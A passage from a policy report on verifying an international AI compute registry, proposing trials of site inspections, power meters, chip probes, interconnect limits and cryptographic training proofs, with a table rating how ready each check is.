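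To prepare for site visits, Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI clusters away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. This separation is much easier to arrange before construction, so it is worth doing even if an agreement is years away. They also suggest delaying some checks until the information is less sensitive, although delayed checks give less warning.

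A cluster registry exists partly to record the size of a country's computing capacity, so none of these safeguards would hide it. A government that regards this figure as a military secret would have to reject the registry.

### Trials that would show which methods are ready

A mock inspection would cost the least. A national regulator could ask an operator to register a site with 10,000 chips and put deliberate errors in the entry. Independent inspectors would then visit without knowing what the errors were. The regulator would measure how many errors they found, how long the visit took, and how much work it interrupted.

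Power meters need to be tested at a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to measure training on many chips but do not yet have the equipment. A convincing trial would last several months, mix training and inference on a schedule unknown to the analysts, and include a team trying to avoid detection. The results should include the number of false alarms per month as well as the share of training detected, since inspectors have to investigate every alarm, true or false.

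Probes on individual chips need the same kind of trial, with several types of chip and dozens of models. Inspectors should witness the baseline recordings, and a separate team should try to corrupt some of them. If the inspectors' tests didn't reveal the corrupted baselines, the method would not be ready to support a treaty.

The next step for interconnect limits is a test on a commercial cluster with hundreds of modern chips. Testers would check whether the operator could load models and serve customers normally under the limit, and whether skilled engineers could still train a useful model. They could also install a gateway device on the same cluster. If honest reruns failed to match 1% of recorded messages, inspectors could not reliably detect a developer that falsified 0.1% of them.

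Cryptographic proofs could first cover one pre-training step of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, then a complete run of a smaller model. A measured overhead below 10% would support the main claim of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. The proofs would also have to cover reinforcement learning before a registry could use them for most frontier models.

### Which claims in a registry inspectors could check

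Most of these methods require inspectors to already know where a cluster is, and none of the meters or devices can find a hidden one.

| Claim in the entry | Most suitable check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster: address and number of chips | Site inspection | Usable now, with access |
| Cluster: inference only | Power meters, chip probes, interconnect limits | Simulations and small experiments |
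| Cluster: complete list of uses | Traffic records and reruns | Designs; perhaps a few years |
| Run: total compute | Counters inside chips | Early to mid-2030s |
| Run: data and method | Cryptographic proof | Proof of concept around 2029, at best |
| Model: registered weights are in use | Reruns of recorded answers, confidential computing | Parts exist; unproven against states |
| Model: capabilities | Tests of the model | Limited by the quality of the tests |
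| Developer: complete list of projects | Interviews and company records | Usable now, but depends on people |

A registrar could therefore start inspecting clusters years before it could independently confirm how much compute every training run used. Until then, it could ask developers to keep logs and checkpoints, then examine those from a few runs at sites where it had already counted the chips.

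Hardware evidence is least helpful for judging a model's capabilities, since compute is only a rough guide to them. Confidential computing could show that testers examined the same weights that customers use, which would stop a developer from submitting a weaker model for testing. But it could not establish whether the tests were good enough to find a dangerous ability.
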